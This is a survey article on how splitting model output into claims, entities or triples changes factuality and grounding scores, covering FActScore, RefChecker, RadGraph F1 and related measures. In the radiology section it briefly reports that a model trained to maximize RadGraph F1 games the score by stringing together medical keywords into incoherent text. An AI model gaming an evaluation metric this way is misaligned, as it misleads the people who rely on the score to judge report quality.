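# How Splitting Text into Claims Changes Factuality and Grounding Scores

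## How a text is split, checked and scored

A factuality score measures how far a text agrees with known facts, and a grounding score measures how far a particular set of documents supports it. Researchers and AI companies use both to evaluate large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can mix correct and incorrect statements in one paragraph, and often in one sentence, so a single verdict of "true" or "false" describes their output poorly. Most automatic measures therefore split the text into small pieces, check each piece separately, and combine the verdicts into a score.

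Papers call the pieces of a split text atomic facts, claims, subclaims, propositions or content units. Here, *unit* covers all of these and means the smallest piece of a text that a measure checks separately. *Decomposition* means both the splitting of a text into units and the resulting list. *ElementCheck* (2026) proposes adapting the fineness of the check to the complexity of each claim, but still describes decomposition followed by retrieval and verification as the typical approach. Because every later step works on the units, an error that appears in none of them goes unchecked.

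### From summaries to chatbots

Scoring a text by its units comes from research on automatic summarization. In the early 2000s the Document Understanding Conference, which compared summarization systems, used a program to cut one human-written summary into clause-sized pieces. Judges then estimated what percentage of each piece's meaning a system's summary expressed, which they found hard to do consistently. In 2004, Nenkova and Passonneau's *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* proposed the Pyramid method as a replacement. Annotators compare several human summaries of the same news stories and mark the passages that express the same content. Each piece of content becomes a "summary content unit", no bigger than a clause, with a weight equal to the number of summaries that contain it. Four sentences about the Lockerbie bombing yielded eleven units, including one of weight 4 (two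 Libyans were officially accused of the bombing) and one of weight 3 (the indictment was in 1991). A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of units.

The method's two inventors also split one set of summaries independently, and their lists produced similar scores. Four summaries scored 0.97, 0.87, 0.83 and 0.82 with one annotator's list, and 0.94, 0.87, 0.84 and 0.74 with the other's. The test was small and its subjects had invented the method, but it suggested that differences between careful human splits need not change the scores much. Later researchers tried to make the method less laborious. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) describes how a 2019 revision dropped the weights and a 2021 system replaced the annotators with a program that labels who did what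 to whom. Researchers still had not settled what counts as one unit. A 2023 definition referred to elementary units that "no longer need to be further split", which *QAPyramid* (2024) calls ambiguous, with some justification.

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to text written by language models. Their unit is the *atomic fact*, a short sentence meant to carry one piece of information, which they modeled on the summary content unit. They had InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI write biographies of 183 people. Human annotators split each biography into atomic facts, 26 to 41 of them on average depending on the system, and other annotators checked each fact against the English Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42.5 percent of InstructGPT's facts, 58.3 percent of ChatGPT's and 71.5 percent of PerplexityAI's. Those systems and their scores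 are now out of date, but researchers still use the procedure.

The Pyramid method, which scores summaries, takes the units that earn credit from reference summaries, so every system is scored against the same fixed list. FActScore, which scores chatbot output, instead extracts its units from the text being tested. An oddity in a fixed list affects all systems about equally, but an extractor may split one system's sentences more finely than another's.

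### The four steps

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) divides the usual procedure into four stages: decompose, retrieve, verify and aggregate. The example at the end of this section follows these stages.

First, an *extractor* splits the text into a list of units. It is usually a language model given an instruction and a few worked examples, though it can also be a parser. FActScore used such an instruction, and many others have followed. In *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), a program cuts the answer into sentences and a language model splits each sentence into claims. The extractor must preserve negation, quantities, time markers and words such as "may", because dropping them can change what a claim means. It has no access to the evidence documents, so that their wording cannot influence the claims it extracts.

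Two extractors can produce quite different lists of claims from the same text. Hu and colleagues show this with a short passage on a Russian fighter aircraft, the Sukhoi Su-57. The passage mentions delays, budget constraints, concerns about the engine and stealth capabilities, and, at the end, the factors that will determine the aircraft's success. FActScore's extractor produced eight units, including "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which does not identify the aircraft or what the factor affects. The extractor from VeriScore, a 2024 measure that keeps only verifiable claims, produced five units and omitted the closing sentence.

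The second step retrieves evidence for each unit. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a retrieval module that queries a source such as Wikipedia or a web search engine for each claim *c*ᵢ and returns a set of snippets *E*ᵢ. In *FactSearch* (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026), a language model writes two search queries per claim and sends them to several search engines at once. The second query is meant to make the evidence less one-sided. When the documents come with the task, this step only involves finding the relevant passage, or is skipped.

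Giving the judging model evidence can change the estimated score a lot, at least with the models of 2023. When Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge InstructGPT's facts from memory, it accepted so many that the estimated score was 82.1 percent, compared with 42.5 percent from human annotators. When they gave ChatGPT retrieved Wikipedia passages, the estimate fell to 47.6 percent.

In the third step, a *checker*, which can be a model or a person, receives one unit with its evidence and returns a verdict, commonly "supported" or "not supported". Some checkers return a number between 0 and 1 instead. The checker normally doesn't see the original text, so it can't use context that the unit leaves out.

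The label "not supported" covers both claims that the source contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts by hand. A third were directly contradicted by a single Wikipedia sentence. For example, PerplexityAI listed a baseball player's award as Pitcher of the Year, but Wikipedia listed it as Pitcher of the Week. Nearly a quarter could be recognized as errors only by reading the whole page, often because the page left out something it would have included if true. Another tenth were mistakes by the annotators.

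The last step combines the verdicts into one result. The most common method takes the share of units that pass. A stricter rule passes a text only if every unit passes; the March 2026 design above flags a whole answer if one claim is unfaithful. Hu and colleagues use a rule in between, counting a text as supported if the harmonic mean of the checker's scores exceeds 0.5. Suppose a checker gives three units 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The text would pass on their ordinary average, 0.63, but it fails on their harmonic mean, about 0.25. One low score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply, though not as far as taking the lowest score would. Hu and colleagues avoid using the lowest score because a single error by the checker could then decide the outcome.

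### Factual precision

The simple share has a name, *factual precision*: the number of supported units divided by the number of all units. Min and colleagues define it as follows. Let *y* be a text, *A*<sub>*y*</sub> the list of units in it, and *C* the source, meaning the text against which the checker compares each unit. Then

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

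where the bracket counts 1 if the source supports unit *a* and 0 if it does not. A model's score is the average of *f* over all the prompts that it answered.

The definition assumes that whether the source supports a unit is not open to debate, that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap, and that every unit is equally important. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later reimplementation with open models, restates these three assumptions unchanged. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they meet these assumptions reasonably well, and they warn against using the score where facts are nuanced or debatable.

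The assumption that every claim is equally important is the first to cause problems. Fang and Mackenzie give an example in which a user asks whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. The model answers that Jupiter is less dense, then quotes the correct densities (1.33 grams per cubic centimetre for Jupiter and 0.69 for Saturn), which show the opposite, and adds an explanation. FactSearch extracts five claims and reports a factuality of 60 percent. The one claim that answers the question is false, but it counts the same as each of the other four.

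Precision also doesn't measure what a text leaves out. A model that declines hard questions or writes a few safe sentences can score higher than one that attempts a full answer. Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models from 2023, had nearly the same precision at the same size, but at 13 billion parameters Vicuna's biographies contained about 51 atomic facts and Alpaca's about 17. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of facts with the score. The number of facts is also useful to report because it is the score's denominator and depends on the extractor.

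The progress a company reports can depend on whether it measures the share of correct units or gives each response an all-or-nothing verdict. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. Individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct, but responses contained an error only 3 percent less often, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per response. The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two models. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 system card, o3 has a slightly lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7 against 12.9 percent) but a higher share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim (22.0 against 20.6 percent). Part of that reversal may arise because only the second figure is limited to major errors.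 By September 2026 OpenAI had moved to scoring whole responses. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the error a user had flagged, but gives no share of claims.

An all-or-nothing verdict is also harder for the checker to get right. On a set of 50 answers, FactSearch with GPT-5.2 as its language model labelled 92.7 percent of individual claims correctly but only 82 percent of whole answers, since one wrong verdict on a claim can make the whole answer's label wrong. The set is small and its answers contain only about three claims each. Longer texts give the checker more chances to make such an error.

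### Factuality and grounding

The same four steps can measure factuality or grounding, depending on the source used to check the claims. *Factuality* is agreement with what is known about the world or, in practice, with evidence found by a search. *Grounding* is support from the documents the model was given, such as a contract to summarize or passages retrieved by a company's search tool. An answer that adds a correct fact from the model's memory loses some grounding but stays just as factual. Repeating a mistake from a supplied report lowers factuality without lowering grounding.

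Models that do well at grounding can do poorly at answering from memory, and vice versa. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested fifteen models on both, using long answers about supplied documents for grounding and short factual questions for memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second in grounding (69.9 percent) and ninth from memory (30.7 percent). OpenAI's o3 came fourth from memory (57.1 percent) and second to last in grounding (36.2 percent). The tests also differ in length and format, so these gaps don't measure the effect of source alone, but calling both scores "accuracy" would hide the fact that a model can rank very differently on each.

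Every automatic factuality score is in one sense a grounding score whose documents come from a search, because it checks whether a source supports a claim. Min and colleagues deliberately ask whether a given source supports a fact and leave open whether the fact is true in an absolute sense, since sources can disagree. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from fiction, where a checker with the right source should accept that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Splitting text into claims therefore raises much the same problem for both kinds of score.

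### One sentence, six scores

The following example, including its people and companies, is invented. A language model receives a short source and writes one sentence about it.

Output: "Ana Ruiz, who never held elected office, sold 40 percent of Norvia to Telcor in 2019 because Norvia had missed two debt payments."

Source: Ruiz sat on the city council from 2004 to 2008. In 2019 she sold 14 percent of Norvia to Telcor. Norvia missed two debt payments in 2020.

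The sentence has three errors: Ruiz did hold elected office, since council seats in this city are filled by election; she sold 14 percent, not 40; and the missed payments came a year after the sale they supposedly caused. Suppose also that the checker never misjudges a unit. The table shows four ways to split the sentence, two of them with a variant. The first uses *entities*, meaning names, dates and similar items. The second uses *triples* of the form (subject, relation, object), without *qualifiers*, which are the times, amounts, conditions and other limits attached to a statement. The third uses atomic facts, and the fourth uses *self-contained claims*, which are sentences that a reader can understand and check without the surrounding text.

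| Form of unit | Units the source supports | Units the source does not support | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and dates | Ana Ruiz; Norvia; Telcor; 2019 | none | 4/4 (100%) |
| Bare triples | (Ruiz, sold stake in, Norvia); (Ruiz, sold stake to, Telcor); (Norvia, missed, debt payments) | (Ruiz, never held, elected office) | 3/4 (75%) |
| Bare triples, "never" dropped | the same three; (Ruiz, held, elected office) | none | 4/4 (100%) |
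| Six atomic facts | Ruiz sold part of Norvia; the buyer was Telcor; the sale took place in 2019; Norvia missed two debt payments | Ruiz never held elected office; Ruiz sold 40 percent of Norvia | 4/6 (67%) |
| Atomic facts, cause added | the same four | the same two; Ruiz sold because Norvia had missed two debt payments | 4/7 (57%) |
| Self-contained claims with qualifiers | none | Ana Ruiz never held elected office; Ana Ruiz sold 40 percent of Norvia to Telcor in 2019; Ana Ruiz sold part of Norvia to Telcor in 2019 because Norvia had already missed two debt payments | 0/3 (0%) |

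The scores range from 0 to 100 percent even when the sentence and source stay the same and the checker makes no mistakes, so a better checker would not narrow the range.

In the top rows of the table, errors never reach the checker. All four names and dates occur in the source, and none of the three errors is in a name or a date. An entity list that included amounts would have caught the 40 percent error. The bare triples cannot record the amount or the time of the missed payments, so two of the three errors are lost. Dropping the word "never" is worse than losing an error, because it turns a false statement about Ruiz into a true one, so the sentence gains a point from the extractor's mistake.

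Scores can also differ when two lists expose the same errors. The seven atomic facts and the three self-contained claims expose the same three errors, but the first list scores 57 percent and the second scores zero. The seven facts include separate units for the sale, the buyer and the year, and each counts as correct. The self-contained claim about the sale combines all of these with the wrong percentage, so the whole claim counts as wrong. Under an all-or-nothing rule, both lists would fail the sentence. The rule would still pass the sentence if only its names and dates were checked, or only the triples without "never".

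Either treatment of the sale is defensible. The model got the buyer and the year right, and a score that ignores this does not distinguish a nearly correct sentence from an entirely fabricated one. But no stake of the stated size was sold, and anyone who relied on the sentence would be wrong about how much of the company changed hands. Wanner and colleagues point out that a measure of this kind attributes the whole score to the model that wrote the text, although some of the error may come from the measure's own decomposition. The model that wrote about Ruiz received six correctly computed scores for one sentence, and it is unclear which of them measures the text.

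## Checking only names, dates and other entities

Entities are the easiest units to extract because they appear in the text word for word, so no sentences have to be rewritten. A program called a named-entity recognizer marks them in the output, a second step looks for each one in the source or in search results, and the score is the share of entities that have a match. The score depends on what counts as an entity and as a match, and researchers who describe their work as "entity-level" have made very different choices on both.

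### Matching names to a source

Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, applied the procedure to machine-written news summaries. They used spaCy, an open-source language-processing library, to find people, organizations, places, buildings, nationalities and events. With *h* for the summary and *s* for the source document, their score is

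$$\text{prec}_s = \frac{N(h \cap s)}{N(h)}$$

where *N*(*h*) is the number of entities in the summary and *N*(*h* ∩ *s*) is the number that also occur in the source. One summary in their study compared coffee drinking in Italy and the Netherlands with coffee drinking in the UK. The article never mentioned the UK, so two of the three names match and the summary scores 67 percent.

Matching is difficult because the same thing can have several names. Nan and colleagues accept a match if any word or run of words from the entity occurs in the source, apart from words such as "the". This correctly matches "Barack Obama" in a summary to "Obama" in the article, but it also matches "Michelle Obama", and it matches "Bank of England" to an article that only mentions England. The rule can also reject a correct name, since "Britain" and "UK" have no word in common. Nan and colleagues left out dates and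 numbers because their form varies so much, so a wrong year or amount does not lower the score. They checked ten human-written summaries by hand and found no mistakes in recognition or matching, but ten summaries with about two names each are too few to show how often the rule fails.

A name can also be correct but missing from the source. On XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries, the human-written summaries score only 79 percent, compared with about 97 percent on another news collection, CNN/Daily Mail. XSum uses the opening sentence of each article as the summary and the rest as the source, which often doesn't repeat the names. The 79 percent is a fair grounding score, but using it as a factuality score would mean counting about a fifth of the names in ordinary journalism as *hallucinated*, the field's word for invented or incorrect content.

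Nan and colleagues suspected that such examples teach models to add names. They removed every training summary sentence with an unmatched name, about a third of XSum, and retrained BART, a summarization model from 2019. Its entity precision rose from 93.6 to 98.2 percent on test articles that had passed the same filter. The model still mentioned 79.6 percent of the names in the human summaries, compared with 80.3 percent before, so the gain did not come simply from avoiding names. An individual summary can still avoid the check by leaving names out. For example, the retrained model's new sentence about coffee says that the desire to drink it may be in our DNA, which an entity check cannot test because the sentence names no person or place.

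The measure is still in use. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026) reports the share of matching names for English summaries of Indian court judgments. It again uses spaCy, and warns that the result depends on the recognizer's accuracy.

### True names in a false statement

The sentence "Brazil beat Germany 7–1 in the semi-final of the 2014 World Cup" has the right teams, score, tournament and year, but Germany won. Every entity matches any report of the game, so a better recognizer or a stricter matching rule would not lower the sentence's score. Nan and colleagues knew about this kind of error, in which the source contains the entities but not the relation between them. They called it much harder to identify and left it to later work because the relation-extraction tools of the time were not accurate enough.

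Question-answering measures from the same period check some relations as well as entities. In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020), one model writes questions about a summary, a second model answers each question once from the summary and once from the source, and the score reflects how similar the answers are. *QAFactEval* (2021) compares several ways of choosing the answers that the questions are built from: named entities, short noun phrases, the longest possible noun phrases, or all of these together. Some relations are checked because the rest of the sentence goes into the question. For example, "Who won the semi-final?" would expose the error about Brazil.

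But every answer is still a name or a noun phrase, so no question directly tests whether something happened. For example, a summary might say that a minister did not sign a treaty when the source says that she did. A question built around the noun phrase would be "What did the minister not sign?", and an answering model that overlooks the "not" may well answer "the treaty" from both texts, so the answers match and the false sentence passes.

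### Flagging entities as the model writes

Despite these gaps, entities have a practical advantage over sentences that an extractor has rewritten, because they have a fixed position in the text. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, wanted to flag errors while a model is still writing. FActScore's procedure is too slow for that because it has to wait for a complete sentence, which can produce tens of claims that each need several searches. An entity occupies particular *tokens*, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes, so labeling the entity also labels those tokens.

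Obeso and colleagues had five open models write long answers to questions that call for many specific details. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then marked the entities in each answer and labelled them as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers used these labels to train *probes*, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate, token by token, whether the model is writing a hallucinated entity. The expensive web search is needed only to make the training data. After that, running a probe adds almost no computation.

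On answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusts the language model reached 0.90. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated entity higher than a randomly chosen supported one, so 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy, which samples ten continuations and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10 percent of supported entities, the better probe detected 72 percent of the hallucinated ones.

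That is a clear improvement, but not enough to rely on. In a test with short factual questions, Obeso and colleagues stopped Llama-3.3-70B whenever the probe's score got too high. The model's accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 27.9 to 50.4 percent, but the share of questions it answered fell from 76.1 to 19.1 percent. Correct answers therefore fell from about 21 to about 10 per hundred questions.

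The labels contain errors too. A human annotator agreed with 84 percent of the labels in a sample of 50. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, their procedure found 81 percent of them and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged entities. The procedure also treats entities with "insufficient information" as hallucinated, so a correct but obscure name counts as an error, much like the missing names in XSum.

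The most important difference from the 2021 measure is that Claude is instructed to check whether an entity is correct in the context of its sentence, not just whether it exists. Claude can therefore catch a real city given as the wrong birthplace. This works less well for the football sentence, where the error could be assigned to either team or both. In such cases Claude sometimes marked a longer stretch of text, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". Half of all marked spans were no longer than five tokens, but the longest are effectively claims. Obeso and colleagues describe false relations between real entities as the core limitation of their approach. The 81 percent is probably weak evidence about such errors, because the planted errors were things like wrong dates and numbers, which are usually confined to one place in the text.

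Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) define "entity" much more broadly in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, counting any meaningful unit, such as "strategic thinking". They took ChatGPT biographies that already had FActScore's atomic facts and labels, and mapped the labels back onto the original words. If the date in "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia" is right and the town is wrong, only the town is labeled hallucinated. Neutral words like "he" and "on" are labeled correct. Each biography has about 120 units, of which 85 percent are correct. In the original FActScore study, 58.3 percent of ChatGPT's atomic facts were correct. The two figures may not cover exactly the same biographies, but much of the gap must come from counting words that could hardly be wrong.

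In the same data, more than half of the hallucinated words were outside the names, dates and numbers that a recognizer would mark. About 74 percent of all words lay outside named entities, and 18 percent of those were in hallucinated units. The rate inside named entities was nearly double that, but ordinary words were much more common.

Later papers reuse the entity approach or extend it beyond entities. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trains new probes on the annotations from Obeso and colleagues. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to find where an entity begins and ends and another to decide whether it is hallucinated. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) scores every token instead of only entities, using labels from large models such as GPT-5. The scored positions are still fixed, but an error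 no longer has to be in a name.

### Radiology labels that record absence

A list of entities can also record negation. Radiology reports consist largely of statements about what is or isn't visible in an image, so a useful measure has to distinguish the two. *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) builds this distinction into its labels. Each entity in a chest X-ray report is either a body part or an observation, and each observation is definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. Three relations connect the entities: one observation suggests another, an observation is located at a body part, or one entity modifies another. Radiologists labelled 500 reports for developing the extractor, and in the training portion they marked about a fifth of all observations as definitely absent.

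To score a generated report, a program extracts labelled entities from it and from a radiologist's report on the same image, then measures the overlap. Suppose the radiologist wrote "No pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lung) and the model wrote "Pleural effusion". Without labels, the entities match completely. RadGraph labels "effusion" as absent in the radiologist's report and present in the model's, so it no longer matches. "Pleural" still matches because it is labelled as a body part, so the model gets half the credit for its entities even though it reversed the finding.

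Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, note that these labels replace the separate contradiction detector that an earlier measure needed. They defined three scores of increasing strictness. The first requires the right entity and label, the second also compares whether the entity has any relation, and the third requires the exact relation and the exact entity it links to. When they used the scores as training rewards, the middle one gave the best results on most measures, perhaps because the strictest so rarely gave credit. *RadGraph F1* now usually means the average of two overlap scores, one for entities and one for relations, as in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026). However, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in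 *RadEval* that implementations differ in how they judge whether an entity or relation is correct.

Nonsense can score well despite the labels. *REVA-PO* (2026) reports that a model trained to maximize RadGraph F1 can raise its score by stringing together common medical keywords, because the extractor picks out isolated terms even when the surrounding sentences are incoherent.

Earlier studies found that RadGraph F1 agreed with radiologists better than any other single measure, according to the review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*. Newer comparisons are much less favourable. Xu and colleagues had radiologists count the errors in 624 generated reports and found no significant correlation between RadGraph F1 and the number of clinically significant errors. GREEN, which uses a language model to identify matching findings and errors, had a significant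 but weak correlation with that number.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, compared RadGraph F1 with scoring by full statements. They split both reports into findings that keep negation, uncertainty, side, severity and measurements, and had a model called Jev judge each finding against the whole other report. The table shows how well several methods ranked reports by total errors on Xu and colleagues' RadEvalExpert set and the smaller RadEvalX. The figures are Kendall correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement with the radiologists' ranking and 0 is none.

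| Method | RadEvalX (100 reports) | RadEvalExpert (624 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 0.227 | 0.014 |
| GREEN | 0.448 | 0.180 |
| Number of findings, with none checked | 0.288 | 0.261 |
| Full findings, judged by Jev | 0.573 | 0.398 |

Checking full findings works much better than checking only entities, but not all of the lead comes from the choice of unit. Longer reports have more room for errors, so simply counting findings beats RadGraph F1 on both sets. Jev's score benefits from length because it adds up discrepancies, whereas RadGraph F1 is a proportion and doesn't. When Huang and colleagues turned the judgments from a longer version of their method into a proportion, its correlation on 200 of the RadEvalExpert reports fell from 0.320 to 0.111. On RadEvalX it fell only from 0.582 to 0.561, so length can't explain the lead there.

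The score also depends on which model acts as the judge. With the same findings added up the same way, an older open model reached only 0.337 on RadEvalX, not far above RadGraph F1. Full statements seem to be the better unit for these reports, but much of their advantage depends on having a model that can judge them.

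## Relational triples and triples with qualifiers

A triple, written (subject, relation, object), records two things and how they are connected. The false sentence about Brazil's 7–1 win over Germany, which passes an entity check, has (Brazil, beat, Germany) as its main triple. A report of the match supports only (Germany, beat, Brazil), so the checker can reject the false triple. But a triple has no slot for the score, the round or the year. An extractor can drop such details, put them in one of the three slots or attach them as qualifiers, and the choice matters a lot.

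### Comparing one list of triples with another

Goodrich, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text*, extracted triples from a machine-written summary and from a human-written reference, then counted how many agreed. Their extractor was a model trained to write triples using a fixed list of relations, such as "date of birth" or "educated at", from Wikidata, a public database of facts. If *F*<sub>*G*</sub> is the set of triples from the generated summary and *F*<sub>*T*</sub> the set from the reference, the score is

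$$\text{fact}_{acc} = \frac{|F'_T \cap F'_G|}{|F'_G|}$$

where the prime marks mean that each set keeps only triples whose subject and relation also occur in the other set. Suppose the reference has Brad Pitt born in 1963 and the summary has 1961. The triples share a subject and a relation but not an object, so the score is 0. ROUGE-1, a standard measure that counts shared words, gives the same pair 0.83. The filter has a cost, though. If the summary also invented a university degree for Pitt and the reference never mentioned his education, the measure would ignore that triple and the score would not change.

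A fixed list of relations makes triples comparable. An extractor that copies relations from the text turns "she was born in that town" into (person, born in, town) and "that town is her birthplace" into (town, is the birthplace of, person), which do not match. In Goodrich and colleagues' test on summaries about actors, triples with copied relations correlated at only 0.26 with human ratings of accuracy, compared with 0.67 for the best version with a fixed list. On summaries about all kinds of topics, the figures were 0.13 and 0.45. Each test used only 30 summaries, and ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, came close to the fixed list both times (0.64 and 0.44). A fixed list also covers only the kinds of fact that Wikidata records. Goodrich and colleagues noted that relations negated with "not" could be difficult for their models.

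Once language models could compare a freely worded triple with a passage of text, researchers no longer needed a fixed list or a second set of triples.

### RefChecker

In *REFCHECKER*, Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) at Amazon built a measure on this idea. The extractor is a language model that receives the user's question, the answer and two worked examples, with an instruction to extract triples whether or not they are true. One example uses a passage about Tesla's robot and gives the triples ("Optimus", "under development by", "Tesla, Inc.") and ("Optimus", "also known as", "Tesla Bot"). The other asks how long a man named Andre Weiss spent at a university. The answer is "11 years", and the example gives the triple ("Andre Weiss at University of Dijon in Paris", "duration", "11 years"). The subject slot includes both the person and the place because a triple has no separate slot for the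 place.

A checker then compares each triple with a reference text and labels it *entailment* if the reference supports it, *contradiction* if the reference conflicts with it, or *neutral* if the reference does neither. FActScore combines the last two as "not supported". RefChecker reports the share of each label in a response and averages these shares over all responses to score a model. Users who want a single result can count entailment as 1, contradiction as −1 and neutral as 0, or give the whole response the worst label that any of its triples received.

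To test the method, Hu, Ru and colleagues collected 300 prompts. A hundred had to be answered from memory, a hundred came with documents retrieved from the web, and the rest came with a clean passage to summarize or answer questions about. Seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and the much weaker Alpaca 7B, produced 2,100 responses, and six annotators labelled about 11,000 triples from them. Two annotators labelled 23 percent of the triples independently and agreed on 95 percent of those. The reference contradicted 25 percent of the claims that models made from memory, 13 percent of those made with retrieved documents and 6 percent of those made with a clean passage.

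### Whether triples helped the checkers

Hu, Ru and colleagues used the same responses to compare four kinds of unit: whole responses, sentences, "sub-sentence" claims like FActScore's atomic facts, and triples. Seven checkers judged each response using each kind of unit. Each response received the worst label among its units, and they compared that label with the human one using macro-F1, which gives each of the three labels equal weight however rare it is.

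They report that triples beat whole responses by about 10 points and sentences beat whole responses by 5, while sub-sentence claims fell 3.5 points below sentences. They blame that drop partly on overlap between the claims and on the loose definition of a sub-sentence, which makes extraction worse. The results for individual checkers are less uniform:

| Checker | Whole response | Sentences | Sub-sentence claims | Triples |
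|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 47.5 | 58.8 |
| Claude 2 | 46.5 | 46.7 | 34.6 | 41.0 |
| AlignScore (a small model) | 46.1 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 57.6 |
| Average of all seven | 47.4 | 52.4 | 47.5 | 55.0 |

The seven checkers gained an average of 7.7 points from judging triples instead of whole responses. The average reaches about 10 only if Claude 2, which did worse on triples, is excluded. Claude 2 tended to judge from its own knowledge, and it labeled 1,830 of the 2,622 neutral triples as contradictions. GPT-4, the best checker of whole responses, gained only 3 points, while the other five checkers, all small models, gained 10 to 14. Splitting into triples therefore helped weak checkers most, but all seven checkers are now out of date.

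A more basic problem with the comparison is that the annotators labelled triples extracted by Claude 2, not whole responses. They removed triples that misrepresented the response, so the reference label for a response had to come from the triples that remained. If a response gives a wrong date and no triple includes it, the reference label treats the response as correct, and a checker that reads the whole response and notices the date is marked wrong. A checker that reads only the triples cannot be penalized in this way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that triples help a checker reproduce labels given to triples, but much weaker evidence that they help it find the errors in a response.

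How much this matters depends on how much the extractor leaves out. Hu, Ru and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge which triples were faithful to the response (precision) and list any missing claims (recall). As extractors, GPT-4 reached 92.4 percent precision and 88.6 percent recall, and Claude 2 reached 89.8 and 86.6 percent. Mistral 7B, a small open model, reached 82.2 and 68.2 percent, but training it on triples from a larger model raised these to 90.5 and 84.8 percent. Human judges put Claude 2's recall higher, at 94.5 percent, on a sample of 30 responses.

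Neither figure shows how often a triple was faithful in what it included but left out a date or a condition. Hu, Ru and colleagues give the example of (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022. A checker that receives this triple without a year cannot determine which period the response was about.

### Which extractor with which checker

The choice of models also affects how well RefChecker agrees with people. The next table shows rank correlations between the automatic and human hallucination rates of individual responses. A response's hallucination rate is the share of its triples labelled neutral or contradicted. "Tuned Mistral" is the small extractor after training, and RoBERTa-NLI is a small model that judges whether one text follows from another.

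| Extractor | Checker | From memory | Retrieved documents | Clean passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Claude 2 | GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Tuned Mistral | GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | RoBERTa-NLI | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Claude 2 | RoBERTa-NLI | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Tuned Mistral | RoBERTa-NLI | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

With GPT-4 as the extractor, replacing the strong checker with the small one lowers the score by 0.20 to 0.25. With GPT-4 as the checker, changing the extractor changes the score by at most 0.12, and no extractor is best in all three settings. The small checker's scores vary more between extractors, by up to 0.20, and are always highest with the tuned Mistral model, which had the lowest recall of the three extractors. Perhaps that model words its triples more simply. An extractor's precision and recall did not predict which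 one would work best with a given checker.

FActScore reached only 0.46, 0.30 and 0.27 on the same responses, but it used the older InstructGPT and ChatGPT. FacTool, another 2023 measure, is a fairer comparison because it used GPT-4 for both steps, and it reached 0.63, 0.39 and 0.33. Even this gap probably overstates the advantage of triples, because the human hallucination rates were also calculated as shares of triples. When Hu, Ru and colleagues ranked the seven models instead of individual responses, the combination of Claude 2 as extractor and GPT-4 as checker agreed most consistently with the human ranking.

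### Adding qualifiers

Databases met the problem of the missing date long before language models did. Wikidata stores a basic triple and lets editors attach qualifiers to it, such as the year in which a population figure applied. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, adapted this structure to free text. A simple fact is a triple. A complex fact is a base triple with *m* qualifiers, each consisting of a label *q* and a value *v*:

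$$\big((\text{subject}, \text{relation}, \text{object}),\ \{(q_i, v_i)\}_{i=1}^{m}\big)$$

Their example is the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." TriQua stores (France, has population of, 64.5 million) with one qualifier for the year and another for the exclusion. RefChecker produces the same triple without qualifiers, followed by ("France's population of 64.5 million", "recorded in", "2026") and a similar triple for the exclusion. Because the year is in a separate triple, the checker has to judge the first triple without it. VeriScore writes a single sentence that includes the population, the year and the exclusion.

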